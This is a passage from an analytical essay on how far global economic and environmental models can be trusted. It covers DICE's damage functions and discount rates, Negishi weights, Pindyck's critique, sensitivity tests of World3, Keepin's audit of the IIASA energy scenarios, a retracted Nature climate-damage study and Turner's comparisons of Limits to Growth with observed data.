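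DICE also assumes that warming reduces each year's output without slowing productivity growth. Some economists think it slows growth itself, in which case the losses compound. If growth fell from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year, output after a century would be about 39 per cent lower than otherwise. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (2019) compares the two approaches for warming of 4.7°C in 2100. A DICE-style function gives a loss of 9 per cent of output in a region made up of the tropics and the global South. A statistical study of growth by Burke and colleagues projected a loss of 75 per cent for the poorest 40 per cent of countries, most of them in that region. Such estimates have their own difficulties, and *Nature* has since retracted one prominent study of this type.

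Many researchers now run several damage functions instead of defending one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the DICE-2023 function alongside several others, including some in which warming slows economic growth. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) averages nine functions, giving more weight to those that better fit the published estimates. Averaging keeps one modeller's choice of function from determining the result. It cannot help much at 6°C of warming, because functions that fit equally well at 2°C get equal weight however much they differ at higher temperatures.

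Agreement between models can also mislead. Sgouridis, Kaya and Csala (2016), in *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation*, tabulated the equations of more than a dozen IAMs and found that five used DICE's damage function. An official who consulted all five would have relied on the same damage assumption each time. Other models calculate damage separately for farming, health, coasts and other sectors. Sgouridis and colleagues argue that this detail creates false confidence because the models ignore how sectors affect one another. If the sea floods farmland in Bangladesh, for example, the farming module still calculates the harvest from temperature alone.

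### What a loss in the next century is worth today

Suppose that economists did agree on the damage. They would still have to decide how much a loss in 2125 should count now. Most begin with a rule that the mathematician Frank Ramsey derived in 1928:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

The first term, ρ, is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. In the second term, η × g, g is the growth rate of consumption per head and η measures inequality aversion, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants will be richer than we are, a dollar will do less for them than for us, so η × g is positive even for someone who cares equally about every generation. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, stress that ρ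 and η are ethical choices and only g is a fact about the world.

The best-known dispute about those choices followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus's 2008 version of DICE had ρ at 1.5 per cent, η at 2 and long-run growth of about 2 per cent, for a rate of 5.5 per cent. Early versions of DICE had ρ at 3 per cent, the value that DeCanio and colleagues attribute to Nordhaus. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as a loss of about $249 today at Stern's rate and $4.73 at Nordhaus's 2008 rate. Stern recommended fast, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended starting slowly.

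Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although people often describe the dispute as being about whether future generations matter. The rest comes from inequality aversion and growth. Weitzman agreed with Stern on the ethical question and set pure time preference (ρ) at zero, but he also set inequality aversion (η) at 3 and growth at 2 per cent, which gave a discount rate of 6 per cent, higher than Nordhaus's.

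Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match observed market returns. At 5.5 per cent a year, $4.73 grows to $1,000 in a century. Spending $100 now to prevent a $1,000 loss a century from now would therefore waste money, since investing $4.73 could compensate the victims in full. The argument is sound if somebody makes the investment, the victims receive the proceeds and money can repair the harm. It is weaker if the present generation spends the $4.73 on itself, or if the harm is a drowned city or an extinct species.

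The opposing camp holds that market rates are the wrong evidence because they reflect how living people trade off their own consumption now against consumption later in their lives, and people not yet born cannot take part. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Weitzman quotes several eminent economists who agreed and notes that many others did not. But anyone who sets the rate on ethical grounds imposes one view of fairness on everybody else. Manski (2025) observes in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists could in principle ask living people how they value later generations, but that in practice researchers choose the rate themselves.

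This ethical choice is easy to overlook in DICE. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered ρ from 1.5 to 1 per cent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5 to match a fall in market interest rates, and gave no ethical argument for the change. They add that their approach makes no case for the fairness of existing incomes, just as a marine biologist passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. That position is reasonable for describing an economy, but the model also uses ρ and η to calculate which climate policy is best, and there choosing their values amounts to a moral judgement.

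Markets don't supply a single discount rate either. For the published version, Barrage and Nordhaus assumed a risk-free return of 2 per cent a year and a premium of 5 per cent for risky investments. They also assumed that projects to cut emissions carry half the usual market risk, which gives a near-term rate of 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 per cent. If such projects carried no market risk, the rate would be 2 per cent. They acknowledge that the evidence for one half is thin.

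Their results for constant discount rates show how much depends on this:

| Discount rate | Value today of a $1,000 loss in a century | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 | $485 |
| 2% | $138 | $176 |
| 3% | $52 | $87 |
| 4% | $20 | $49 |
| 5% | $8 | $32 |

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the risk-free discount rate for long-term public projects. Their recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent. Despite this spread, more than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a rate.

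The economists' median discount rate of 2 per cent equals the risk-free return in DICE-2023, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether to add a premium for risk. That disagreement is enough to change the advice, because limiting warming to 2°C passes the model's cost-benefit test at a constant 2 per cent but fails it under the standard settings. The survey does not show that 2 per cent is correct, because economists know more than other people about returns and growth, but their training gives them no special authority on what one generation owes another.

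A severe enough catastrophe can outweigh even a high discount rate. Weitzman imagined that warming has no effect for 150 years and then permanently reduces consumption. With his parameters, everything after that date counts for only about 0.25 per cent of total welfare. Avoiding the certain loss of half of all consumption would then justify a sacrifice today of less than half a per cent. But utility falls very steeply as people approach destitution. When η is 3, losing 99 per cent of consumption makes the welfare term in his formula 10,000 times as bad. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of such a loss would justify giving up about 10 per cent of consumption in every year from now on. The justified sacrifice therefore depends most on the catastrophic end of the damage curve, which is the least understood part.

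### Whose losses count

DICE has one average consumer per period, so it cannot distinguish a loss in India from a loss in the United States. In the 2010 draft of his paper, Weitzman described this as a world of identical clones. He thought uneven suffering was itself a reason to model damage as rising more steeply with temperature.

Regional models report losses separately for each region, but their builders then have to decide how to add them up. *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) uses a model based on RICE, the regional version of DICE, in which warming of 2°C costs India 1.55 per cent of its output and the United States 0.56 per cent. If, for illustration, the average American consumes $40,000 a year and the average Indian $4,000, the American loses $224 and the Indian $62, so the American's loss is more than three times as large in dollars. But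 if an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, at the rate in the DICE working paper, it is worth about 32 times as much to the Indian, and the Indian's welfare loss is nearly nine times as large as the American's.

A computer told to maximise world welfare on those terms would cut emissions, but it would also move money from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes were equal. Modellers who wanted advice on climate policy rather than on redistributing the world's income prevented this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. They multiply each region's utility by a weight inversely proportional to the value of an extra dollar there. In the example, the American's utility gets 32 times the weight of the Indian's. An extra dollar then counts the same in both places, so a transfer between them doesn't raise the weighted total, and the model leaves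 the distribution of income as it is.

The case for the weights is practical, because rich countries have shown no intention of equalising world incomes and a climate policy that assumed they would would be useless. But the weights also affect how climate damage counts. In the example, they restore the comparison in dollars, so the American's $224 outweighs the Indian's $62. Elizabeth Stanton's *Negishi Welfare Weights in Integrated Assessment Models* (2011) argued that few users of the models knew about this ethical assumption.

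The weights are also hard to reconcile with the Ramsey rule, which discounts losses to our richer descendants partly because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. Applied between regions, the same principle would favour poor people alive today, but the weights cancel it. A modeller who accepts inequality aversion between generations and rejects it between regions needs a reason for the difference. The political difficulty of transfers is a reason for the model not to recommend them, but it doesn't explain why a poor person's losses should count for less.

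Fairness between regions also matters in process-based IAMs, because the cheapest way to meet a climate target determines how much each region cuts. Suppose that in a poor region the first million tonnes of cuts cost almost nothing, and each further million raises the cost of cutting the next tonne by $1. In a rich region, that cost rises three times as fast. If the two must cut 120 million tonnes between them, the cheapest plan has the poor region cut 90 million and the rich region 30 million. The last tonne then costs $90 to cut in both regions, so a single carbon price of $90 would produce the same result.

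This plan costs $5.4 billion, compared with $7.2 billion if each region cut 60 million tonnes, which is a good argument for it. The poor region, however, makes three-quarters of the cuts and pays $4.05 billion of the bill. The rich region could pay for cuts abroad and still save money, but the cost calculation does not require it to. A minister who sees only the resulting pathway might mistake the poor region's cuts for its fair share. The IPCC acknowledged in its 2022 report on mitigation that most of its global pathways make no explicit assumptions about global equity.

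Modellers make other choices of this kind when they set prices. Sgouridis and colleagues note that cost-benefit studies often tie the value of a life to income, which can make a life in a rich country worth up to 15 times as much as one in a poor country. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* assumes that countries become less vulnerable to climate change as they get richer. The assumption is plausible for air conditioning and sea walls, but it makes a poor country's projected losses depend on a growth forecast, with slower growth implying larger losses.

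Manski proposes that economists specify what they mean by fairness. He notes that discounted world product, the usual measure in climate models, ignores how income is distributed among people now alive. In his alternative, each person's utility depends partly on their own circumstances and partly on how equal the society is, and he works out how the best policy changes with the strength and type of the preference for equality. He also shows that different kinds of equality often conflict. In medicine, for instance, giving two groups the same treatment leaves them with unequal health if they respond differently to it. A uniform carbon price raises a similar conflict, because charging the same for every tonne burdens some people more than others. Readers who disagree with the specified preference can change the formula and see what follows, though the formula doesn't tell them which kind of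 equality to choose.

### Pindyck's charge of illusory precision

The economist Robert Pindyck concluded from these problems that governments should stop using IAMs to set policy. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called them "close to useless" for that purpose and said they created an illusory "perception of knowledge and precision". Two years later he wrote that "close to useless" had been generous. He compared IAMs with the models behind *The Limits to Growth*, which in his view had won people's trust largely because they needed a computer. He rated IAMs above those models because their builders do try to use climate science and economics, but he thought neither discipline established which equations to write.

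He claimed that a modeller could get almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the inputs. The DICE-2023 results support this claim, since changing only the discount rate moves the figure from $32 to $485.

He also argued that the choice of model hardly matters once the discount rate is fixed, which made the model "almost a distraction". Barrage and Nordhaus report the same pattern and find it reassuring. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, DICE puts the social cost of CO2 at $176 a tonne. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, arrived at $185 with a separate model called GIVE, which adds up damage in four sectors. The agreement carries some weight because GIVE does not use DICE's damage curve. But it would disappear if DICE used the damage function based on Howard and Sterner's work, which nearly doubles DICE's baseline figure under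 the same discounting assumptions. Pindyck therefore overstates his point too, because the discount rate nearly determines the result only among models that make similar assumptions about damage.

He goes too far again when he says that DICE's damage function comes "out of thin air". The 2023 version draws on a survey of published estimates, which give it some support up to about 4°C of warming, though his description is fair beyond that.

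Many modellers give each uncertain parameter a range of values, run the model thousands of times and report the spread. Pindyck replied that this cannot make up for not knowing the equation. If damage rises with the cube of temperature, random values for the coefficients of a quadratic will produce the wrong spread. Rennert and colleagues report a range of $44 to $413 around their estimate of $185. The range shows the uncertainty far better than a single number, but it applies only to a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, DICE gives $485, which is outside the range.

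Pindyck's claim that such results fool policymakers is about how people read them, and he gave no evidence for it. Barrage and Nordhaus report how each discount rate affects their results, state the limits of their damage function and call their assumptions about international cooperation highly optimistic. Someone who reads their paper will not think the results are more precise than they are. The danger is greater for someone who sees only "$66 a tonne" in a briefing or an official table of carbon values.

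He proposed asking experts directly about catastrophe instead of using the models. They would estimate the probability that, under current policies, climate change will reduce world output by, say, 10, 30 or 50 per cent fifty years from now, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. In his example, these losses have probabilities of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, so the expected loss is 7.5 per cent of output. Dividing the present value of avoiding the losses by the tonnes of emissions that must be cut gives a rough social cost of carbon. If avoiding them were worth $60 trillion and required cutting a trillion tonnes, the result would be $60 a tonne. This is an average over all those tonnes, whereas the social cost of carbon is usually defined as the harm done by one additional tonne.

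The method needs no damage function and is simple enough for a minister to follow on one sheet of paper, but it still needs a discount rate. The expected loss of 7.5 per cent is equivalent to a loss today of about 4.6 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent, and 0.7 per cent at 5 per cent.

Defenders of IAMs reply that experts also rely on models, in their heads, and that it is better to write a model down. Forrester told Congress much the same in 1970. Pindyck anticipated this objection and answered that the equations in an IAM are already the opinion of one expert, the modeller, and that asking many experts at least reveals how far they disagree. He did not mind if some of them relied on an IAM. But if several experts had all learned from DICE, their answers would only look independent, and nobody could find the shared assumption by reading their probabilities. Weitzman could find the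 exponent in DICE and change it because the model was written down.

Pindyck later carried out such a survey, in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019). The answers implied $200 a tonne or more, though they varied widely between experts. When he removed outliers and kept only experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell by at least half, to between $80 and $100, so his result also depended heavily on a choice he had to make.

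## What happens when the models are re-run with changed inputs

Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to measure how much the output depends on them, as DICE's social cost of carbon depends on the discount rate. It can reveal that a confident conclusion depends on a number nobody could defend, but it cannot show whether the equations are right, an objection Nordhaus raised about World3.

### Three changes of 10 per cent

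In 1976 P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh altered each parameter in World3 by a small percentage to find which mattered most, then combined the most influential changes. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) quotes Vermeulen and de Jongh's most striking result, that the population no longer collapses if three parameters change by 10 per cent each in 1975.

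In one of the runs, industry needed 10 per cent more capital for the same output, machines wore out 10 per cent sooner, and consumption took a 10 per cent larger share of what industry produced. All three changes slow industrial growth. A simplified formula shows why their combined effect is so large:

growth rate of capital = share of output reinvested / capital needed per unit of output − 1 / lifetime of machines

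Suppose people consume 43 per cent of industrial output, farms and services take 22 per cent, and industry reinvests the remaining 35 per cent. If each unit of yearly output needs three units of capital and machines last 14 years, capital grows by 0.35 / 3 − 1 / 14, or about 4.5 per cent a year. If the consumption share and the capital needed per unit of output are each 10 per cent higher, and machine life is 10 per cent shorter, capital grows by 0.307 / 3.3 − 1 / 12.6, or about 1.4 per cent a year. It then takes about 51 years to double instead of 16. The growth rate is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can cut it by two-thirds.

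The result weakens the book's claim that collapse was the most probable outcome of present trends, because estimates of such quantities can easily be wrong by 10 per cent. It weakens the book's advice much less, because the World3 team wanted industrial capital to stop growing, and these changes avoid the collapse by slowing that growth.

*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) draws a harsher conclusion from the 1976 study, that the World3 team had to "tune" sensitive parameters to get the published results. But sensitivity shows only that tuning would have been easy, and showing that the team did it would require evidence of how they chose the numbers.

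Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, say that early studies that re-ran models with changed inputs assessed the parameters too generically and reached some incorrect conclusions. A uniform change of 10 per cent can overstate the uncertainty in a well-measured quantity and understate it in one that the modellers guessed.

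### A million runs of World3

Heath and colleagues gave each parameter its own range, based where possible on the data that the World3 team had used. Where the data were too sparse, they assigned a standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the average. They set it at 15 to 20 per cent of the parameter's value if the parameter rested on intuition or a single source, and lower if the parameter was better supported. They admit that these percentages were essentially arbitrary. They then ran the model a million times with random values for every parameter, which is called Monte Carlo analysis.

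The numerical results varied widely. The standard deviation of population reached about 1.5 billion people, in a model whose standard run peaks at about seven billion. The paper reports this as a normalised standard deviation of 0.43, or 43 per cent of the 1970 population, not of the projected population. On the same scale, the standard deviation was 0.54 for industrial output per head and 3.6 for pollution. For 2030, the middle half of the runs covered a range of 1.5 billion people and the middle 90 per cent a range of 3.76 billion.

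The shape of the curves varied much less. According to Heath and colleagues, more than 95 per cent of the runs produced trends of nearly the same shape. Some runs avoided a sharp decline without any change of policy, but they were rare.

This differs from the 1976 result because Vermeulen and de Jongh combined changes that all pushed industrial growth in the same direction, whereas random errors mostly offset one another. If each of the three parameters had a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the chance that all three would be wrong by at least that much in the direction that slows growth would be about 0.4 per cent. This assumes, as in the Monte Carlo study, that errors in different parameters are independent. If the modellers had been generally too optimistic about industry, such combinations would be more likely.

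The evidence for the 95 per cent figure is also weaker than it looks. The paper supports it with percentile lines, which show the value that a given share of the runs stayed below in each year. Such a line joins points from different runs, so its rise and fall do not prove that each run rose and fell. A plot of 100 individual runs is better evidence. Most follow the standard run's path, but two rise slowly throughout and one stays low.

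All of the million runs used the same equations. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no explicit sector for renewable resources, which makes the model "nearly guaranteed to produce a 'collapse'". Their study therefore answers critics who thought that small errors in the data would overturn the general result, but not Nordhaus, who objected to the equations.

### Adding technical progress and starting earlier

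The Sussex group changed the equations in the model behind *The Limits to Growth* to include continuous technical progress. American Scientist calls their book the most carefully argued rebuttal of that work. MacNeil (2025) recounts the results in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*. With progress in farming alone, harvests reached no physical limit within the period the model covered. Progress in every sector postponed the predicted catastrophes indefinitely.

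The World3 team replied, with some sarcasm, that exponential growth of course becomes possible if you add "exponential technologies" to the model. They argued that real technology arrives late and in jumps, costs money and can do harm. The reply is fair, but the same objection applies to their own model, whose fixed limits make growth end. Re-running the models cannot show whether real technology will improve fast enough to pass a threshold like the one Nordhaus later calculated.

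The Sussex group also ran World3 from earlier starting dates, and World3's builders objected that running the model backwards was not a fair test. The objection has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose that emissions are constant and that the environment clears half of any excess pollution every ten years. An error in the starting stock then halves every decade in a forward run but doubles every decade in a backward run, where after a century it is 1,024 times as large. A backward run can therefore produce absurd values even if the equations are correct. A forward run that starts from historical estimates for an earlier year avoids this problem, though it needs reliable data for that year.

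### Rebuilding an energy study with a calculator

The energy study at IIASA, the research institute near Vienna, was far larger than World3. It involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries and took more than 225 person-years and a research budget of about $6.5 million. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), presented a high and a low scenario for the world's energy supply up to 2030. The study's leaders used these scenarios to draw several conclusions they called robust, including a large role for nuclear power.

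Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models behind its energy scenarios, but dropped his original project to investigate what he found. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he calculated that the scenarios' conclusion about nuclear power would require the world to complete a large new plant every four to six days for fifty years.

The scenarios relied on three computer models. One estimated how much energy people would use. A second, MESSAGE, which the IPCC later drew on, then searched for the cheapest supply that would meet this demand within limits the modellers set. A third, IMPACT, calculated what the new energy system would require from the rest of the economy. A widely published diagram showed information passing between the models until their results agreed.

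Keepin wanted to know how much of the output he could reproduce from the inputs alone. He accepted the demand figures as given, so his audit covers only the supply side. He worked in most detail on a region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan, Australia and South Africa.

Coal was the easiest case. The modellers had capped the region's annual coal output at 550 gigawatt-years in 1980, 800 in 2000 and 1,000 from 2015. (A gigawatt-year is the energy that one gigawatt of power delivers in a year.) Mining the maximum every year would use about 46,000 gigawatt-years by the end of the period. The inputs included 92,900 in the cheapest category, so cheap coal would not run out in that time. He therefore copied the yearly maximums into his own scenario, and they matched the published results.

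The region had 17,480 gigawatt-years of oil in its cheapest category. At the maximum rate, it would have used 16,875 by the end of the five-year period labelled 2015 and 18,175 by the end of the next, so the cheapest oil runs out during that later period and production moves to the next category. His estimates again agreed almost perfectly with the published scenario.

For electricity, he ranked the sources by cost and used as much of the cheapest as the limits allowed, then the next cheapest, until he had met the demand. This method reproduced the published mix of power plants in the high scenario up to 2010. The results differed somewhat after 2015, partly because MESSAGE included a penalty for leaving coal plants idle.

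Keepin concluded that the supply projections were opinion rather than credible scientific analysis, because the model's output mostly repeated the assumptions people had put into it. The report offered little evidence for those assumptions and called some of them "guesstimates". He stressed that he was criticising only the scenarios, and praised the study's data on regions that earlier work had neglected.

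### How a 2 per cent cost advantage favoured breeder reactors

The audit also found that small changes in cost could transform the scenarios. The most important case involved light-water reactors, which are the standard commercial nuclear plants, and fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they consume and are therefore attractive if uranium becomes scarce.

The modellers assumed that electricity from light-water reactors would cost $136 per kilowatt-year, and that breeders would become available in 2000 at $143. In the high scenario for the region above, the cheap uranium ran out in 2005 and the price of uranium rose from $66 to $110 a kilogram. This added $10 to the cost of electricity from light-water reactors, making breeders $3, or about 2 per cent, cheaper. Because MESSAGE minimised total cost, that was enough for breeders to expand as fast as the limits allowed while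 light-water reactors declined.

| Source of electricity | Cost before 2005 | Cost from 2005 | Cost from 2005 if nuclear is 16% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | $85 | $85 | $85 |
| Light-water reactor | $136 | $146 | $169 |
| Fast breeder reactor | $143 | $143 | $166 |
| Coal | $152–154 | $152–154 | $152–154 |

The date of the price jump depended on another uncertain input, the amount of cheap uranium. In the low scenario for Latin America, the modellers had put 1.6 per cent of the region's uranium in the cheap category. When Keepin raised this to 8.7 per cent, the jump moved beyond 2030 and the region built no breeders.

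He then tested the low scenario for the United States and Canada. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16 per cent, which made coal cheaper than either kind of reactor, and raised the limit on coal mining by what he described as 7 per cent. Coal's share of electricity in 2030 rose from 8 to 85 per cent, and nuclear power's share fell from 77 per cent to zero.

IIASA had published a sensitivity analysis, but its test of electricity costs could not have detected this problem because it doubled the cost of every source at once, leaving their order by cost unchanged. A 1975 report from the institute on a forerunner of MESSAGE had come closer, finding that changes in cost could move one technology's share of the energy supply anywhere from zero to more than 70 per cent. The later documentation did not cite those findings.

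### IIASA's replies

Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, defended the study, which Häfele had led. They put the two changes for North America into MESSAGE itself and got a result in about five minutes. Nuclear output in 2030 fell from 491 to 160 gigawatt-years but did not disappear, while coal output rose from 52 to 382.

They also found a serious flaw in the audit. Its figure of a 7 per cent increase came from comparing the total coal needed over the whole period with the total the original limits allowed. But most of the extra mining came in the later years, and by 2030 mining exceeded the original limit by almost 40 per cent. They reasonably objected to calling this a minor change.

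Their figures nevertheless support Keepin's main point. When they raised nuclear costs by 16 per cent and the limit on coal by only 7 per cent, nuclear output fell by about two-thirds. With the same higher costs and the coal limit raised by 40 per cent, only 17 gigawatt-years of nuclear power remained. Keepin had exaggerated how small a change would eliminate nuclear power, but he was right that its large role depended on uncertain costs.

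Much of the rebuttal concerned the models' purpose, which Häfele and Rogner said was to keep a large set of assumptions consistent, not to forecast. They said they already knew that a least-cost model could switch completely from one technology to another for a tiny saving. The hard work, they said, had been choosing inputs such as how much coal each part of a region could mine or ship. "There is nothing easier than a solved problem," they wrote, and anyone could reproduce the results once the inputs had been chosen.

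They defended the breeder result in the same way. Other parts of the study had found that light-water reactors alone would exhaust the available uranium soon after 2020 or 2030, so the world would need breeders whatever the exact cost. This is a better argument than a $3 advantage, but it depends on estimates of uranium and future demand. MESSAGE added little to the argument, though readers who saw only the scenarios might think that a large computer model had confirmed it.

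In *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* (1984), Leo Schrattenholzer, who had worked on the models, explained why their outputs followed the inputs so closely. When the study began, many experts doubted that the world could meet its future energy demand at all. He writes that the team, more concerned with finding any workable combination than the cheapest one, pushed estimates of supply up and demand down until they just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization".

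That explains the match, but it also means the limits largely determined the answer, so the case for each scenario depended on the evidence for those limits. Schrattenholzer added that people had deliberately checked and adjusted the information passing between the models, which made the results easier to understand. His colleagues called this human judgement "a virtue, not a vice". They may be right, but the published diagram gave much more prominence to the computer models, and the feedback from IMPACT that would have closed the loop existed only "in theory".

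### Thompson's circular walk

The anthropologist Michael Thompson, who worked at IIASA during the dispute, accepted the finding that the outputs followed from the inputs. In *Among the Energy Tribes*, Thompson (1984) compared such modelling to a circular walk. The modellers may learn a great deal on the way, because they have to work out which quantities matter and how they fit together. But he asked why sponsors would spend millions of dollars on the walk if everyone knew it was circular. He reasoned that the sponsors either were fools or did not know it was circular.

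He thought researchers should study where the assumptions came from. He argued that energy experts fell into three groups with different beliefs about nature and society. One thought current growth could continue, another wanted a gradual, planned transition, and the third wanted radical change at once. Each group found its own scenarios credible and the others' absurd, so re-running a model that started from one group's assumptions would not persuade the other two.

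Thompson goes too far when he includes *The Limits to Growth* among the models that merely return their assumptions. World3's population curve emerged from interactions among many equations, and people could not easily foresee how it would respond to a change. His criticism fits the supply side of the IIASA study much better. That work was still useful, but mostly to the people who built the models. A minister who received only the finished scenarios saw assumptions that looked like findings.

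His question about where assumptions come from also matters for detecting tuning. Keepin mentions a 1966 study that found breeders clearly cheaper than light-water reactors and helped to justify spending 96 million German marks on two prototypes. A later investigation found that someone had tuned certain inputs to favour that conclusion. The audit of the IIASA scenarios produced no comparable evidence about how the team chose its costs, so although it showed that the scenarios depended on a convenient number, it did not establish that anyone chose it for that reason.

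### One country in an estimate of climate damage

A re-run exposed a problem in the data behind an estimate of the economic damage from climate change. In April 2024 *Nature* published the estimate, in a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They used records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall had affected economic growth. From this they projected that by the middle of the century climate change would make world income 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise be, with a likely range of 11 to 29 per cent.

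The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used a damage function based on the study in the scenarios it released in November 2024. Banks and their supervisors use such scenarios to examine how climate change might affect loans and investments.

The economists Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang repeated the analysis without Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995 to 1999 contained errors. The projected loss of world output in 2100 under high emissions fell from about 62 per cent to 23 per cent.

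A simple average shows how one place can have so much influence. Suppose that a hot year lowers growth by 1 percentage point in each of 99 regions, but faulty records make the drop look like 60 points in the hundredth. The average effect is then 1.59 points instead of 1, and that one region accounts for more than a third of the total. The study used a more complicated statistical method, but extreme values can distort that kind of estimate in the same way. A projection to 2100 then applies the distorted estimate to the whole world for decades.

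Kotz, Levermann and Wenz kept Uzbekistan but corrected its data. They also added statistical controls and allowed for neighbouring regions not providing fully independent evidence. The mid-century range widened from 11–29 per cent to 6–31 per cent. They agreed that the changes were too large for an ordinary correction and said they would submit a revised version. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

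Removing Uzbekistan showed that the projection for 2100 depended far too heavily on one country. Correcting the data barely changed the middle of the mid-century range but showed that the original range was too narrow, a clear case of false precision that the peer reviewers had missed. Neither re-run shows that climate damage will be small, because the revised range still includes losses of almost a third of world income.

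The central banks' scenarios show how such an error can spread. A bank that tested its loans against them received a projected path for the economy but not the Uzbek records behind it, so it could have varied its own assumptions for years without finding the error.

### What critics needed to see

Each of these findings depended on access to more than the published conclusions. Heath and colleagues rewrote World3 in a modern programming language from the code printed in the 1974 technical report, and checked their version against the published standard run. Critics in 1972 did not have that report. Hecox notes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976) that the team had promised it "shortly" but took more than two and a half years to release it. A few groups, including the one at Sussex, saw drafts earlier, and he thought a timely rebuttal would have been impossible without them.

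The Potsdam team had made the data and code for their study of climate damage public, so other economists could remove a country and repeat the whole calculation instead of arguing about whether the result seemed too high.

Keepin had 570 pages of documentation and the computer printouts of the final scenarios. An earlier critic of the same models had lacked the detailed documentation, but even having it was less useful than being able to run the program. Keepin did his tests by hand, while the IIASA team, which could run MESSAGE, showed that some nuclear power remained. An AI adviser that writes its own model would need to supply the program and every input along with its recommendation before an outsider could check the model by hand or by running it.

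A model's written description may leave out the inputs that determine its result. In the low scenario for Africa and South Asia, breeder reactors expanded at the maximum rate even though cheap uranium never ran out and light-water reactors remained cheaper. Keepin traced this to the computer's input files, where someone had lowered the cost of coal-fired power for the first 25 years, a change the published documentation did not mention. The lower cost had apparently held back the light-water reactors and left a gap for breeders to fill.

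## How the projections compare with what happened

Re-running a model shows which assumptions drive its results, but testing those assumptions requires comparing its projections with what happened. World3's projections are more than fifty years old, and researchers have checked them against real data several times. Energy and climate projections are also old enough to test.

### What the 1972 book said about 2000

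In every scenario in *The Limits to Growth*, the world economy is still growing in 2000, as Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*. Yet critics have often said that the book predicted collapse by 2000 and was therefore wrong. Turner found an early source of confusion in a 1972 New York Times review. The reviewers attributed to the book a statement that reserves of vital materials would run out within 40 years, but the book had credited it to the US Bureau of Mines. Later critics took short lifetimes for minerals from one column of a table and ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves. In 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme repeated the claim that the book had predicted collapse by 2000.

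The standard run's decline begins well after 2000, so data up to that year could test only the growth that comes before the collapse.

### Thirty years of data

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's scenarios: the standard run, a "comprehensive technology" scenario, and a "stabilized world" in which people also limit their families and their consumption. For each variable he calculated:

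normalised error = √(average squared gap between model and data) / average of the data

An error of 0.1 means the typical gap between projected and observed values is 10 per cent of the variable's average level. For the standard run, every variable except the death rate had an error below 0.2. The other two scenarios fitted much worse, generally projecting too much food, services and goods, and too little pollution.

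The standard run's growth phase was therefore roughly right for thirty years, which is a success for a model this simple. But the test was easier than this suggests. Turner scaled most of the data to equal the model's values in 1970, so he tested growth since then, not levels. Population matched because errors in the birth rate and the death rate cancelled out. The two rejected scenarios assumed measures that the world never adopted, such as recycling 75 per cent of materials, and their poor fit mainly reflects that. Turner called the comparison as much a test of the scenarios as of the model.

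The resource projections were harder to check, because nobody knows how much fuel was originally in the ground. Turner used a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules and a high one of 150,000. The world had burned roughly 14,000 by 2000, which left 76 per cent on the low estimate and 91 per cent on the high one. All three scenarios fell within or close to that range, so the data could not rule any of them out.

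The more serious limitation is that neither cause of collapse had begun to operate. In World3, extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until about half the resources are gone, and its share climbs steeply only after that. Pollution must reach 40 times its 1970 level before it shortens lives by 10 per cent. Turner measured pollution by the rise in carbon dioxide since 1900, which in 2000 was 2.7 times its 1970 level. A version of World3 in which scarcity and pollution did no harm would have fitted the data about as well.

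### Dates that have now passed

In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) extended the comparison to 2010, with industrial data only to 2007, and concluded from the graphs that the world was still closely tracking the standard run. He asked whether the 2008 financial crisis might be an early sign of the collapse. In the standard run, industrial output per head starts to fall sharply in about 2015, and the death rate starts to rise in about 2020.

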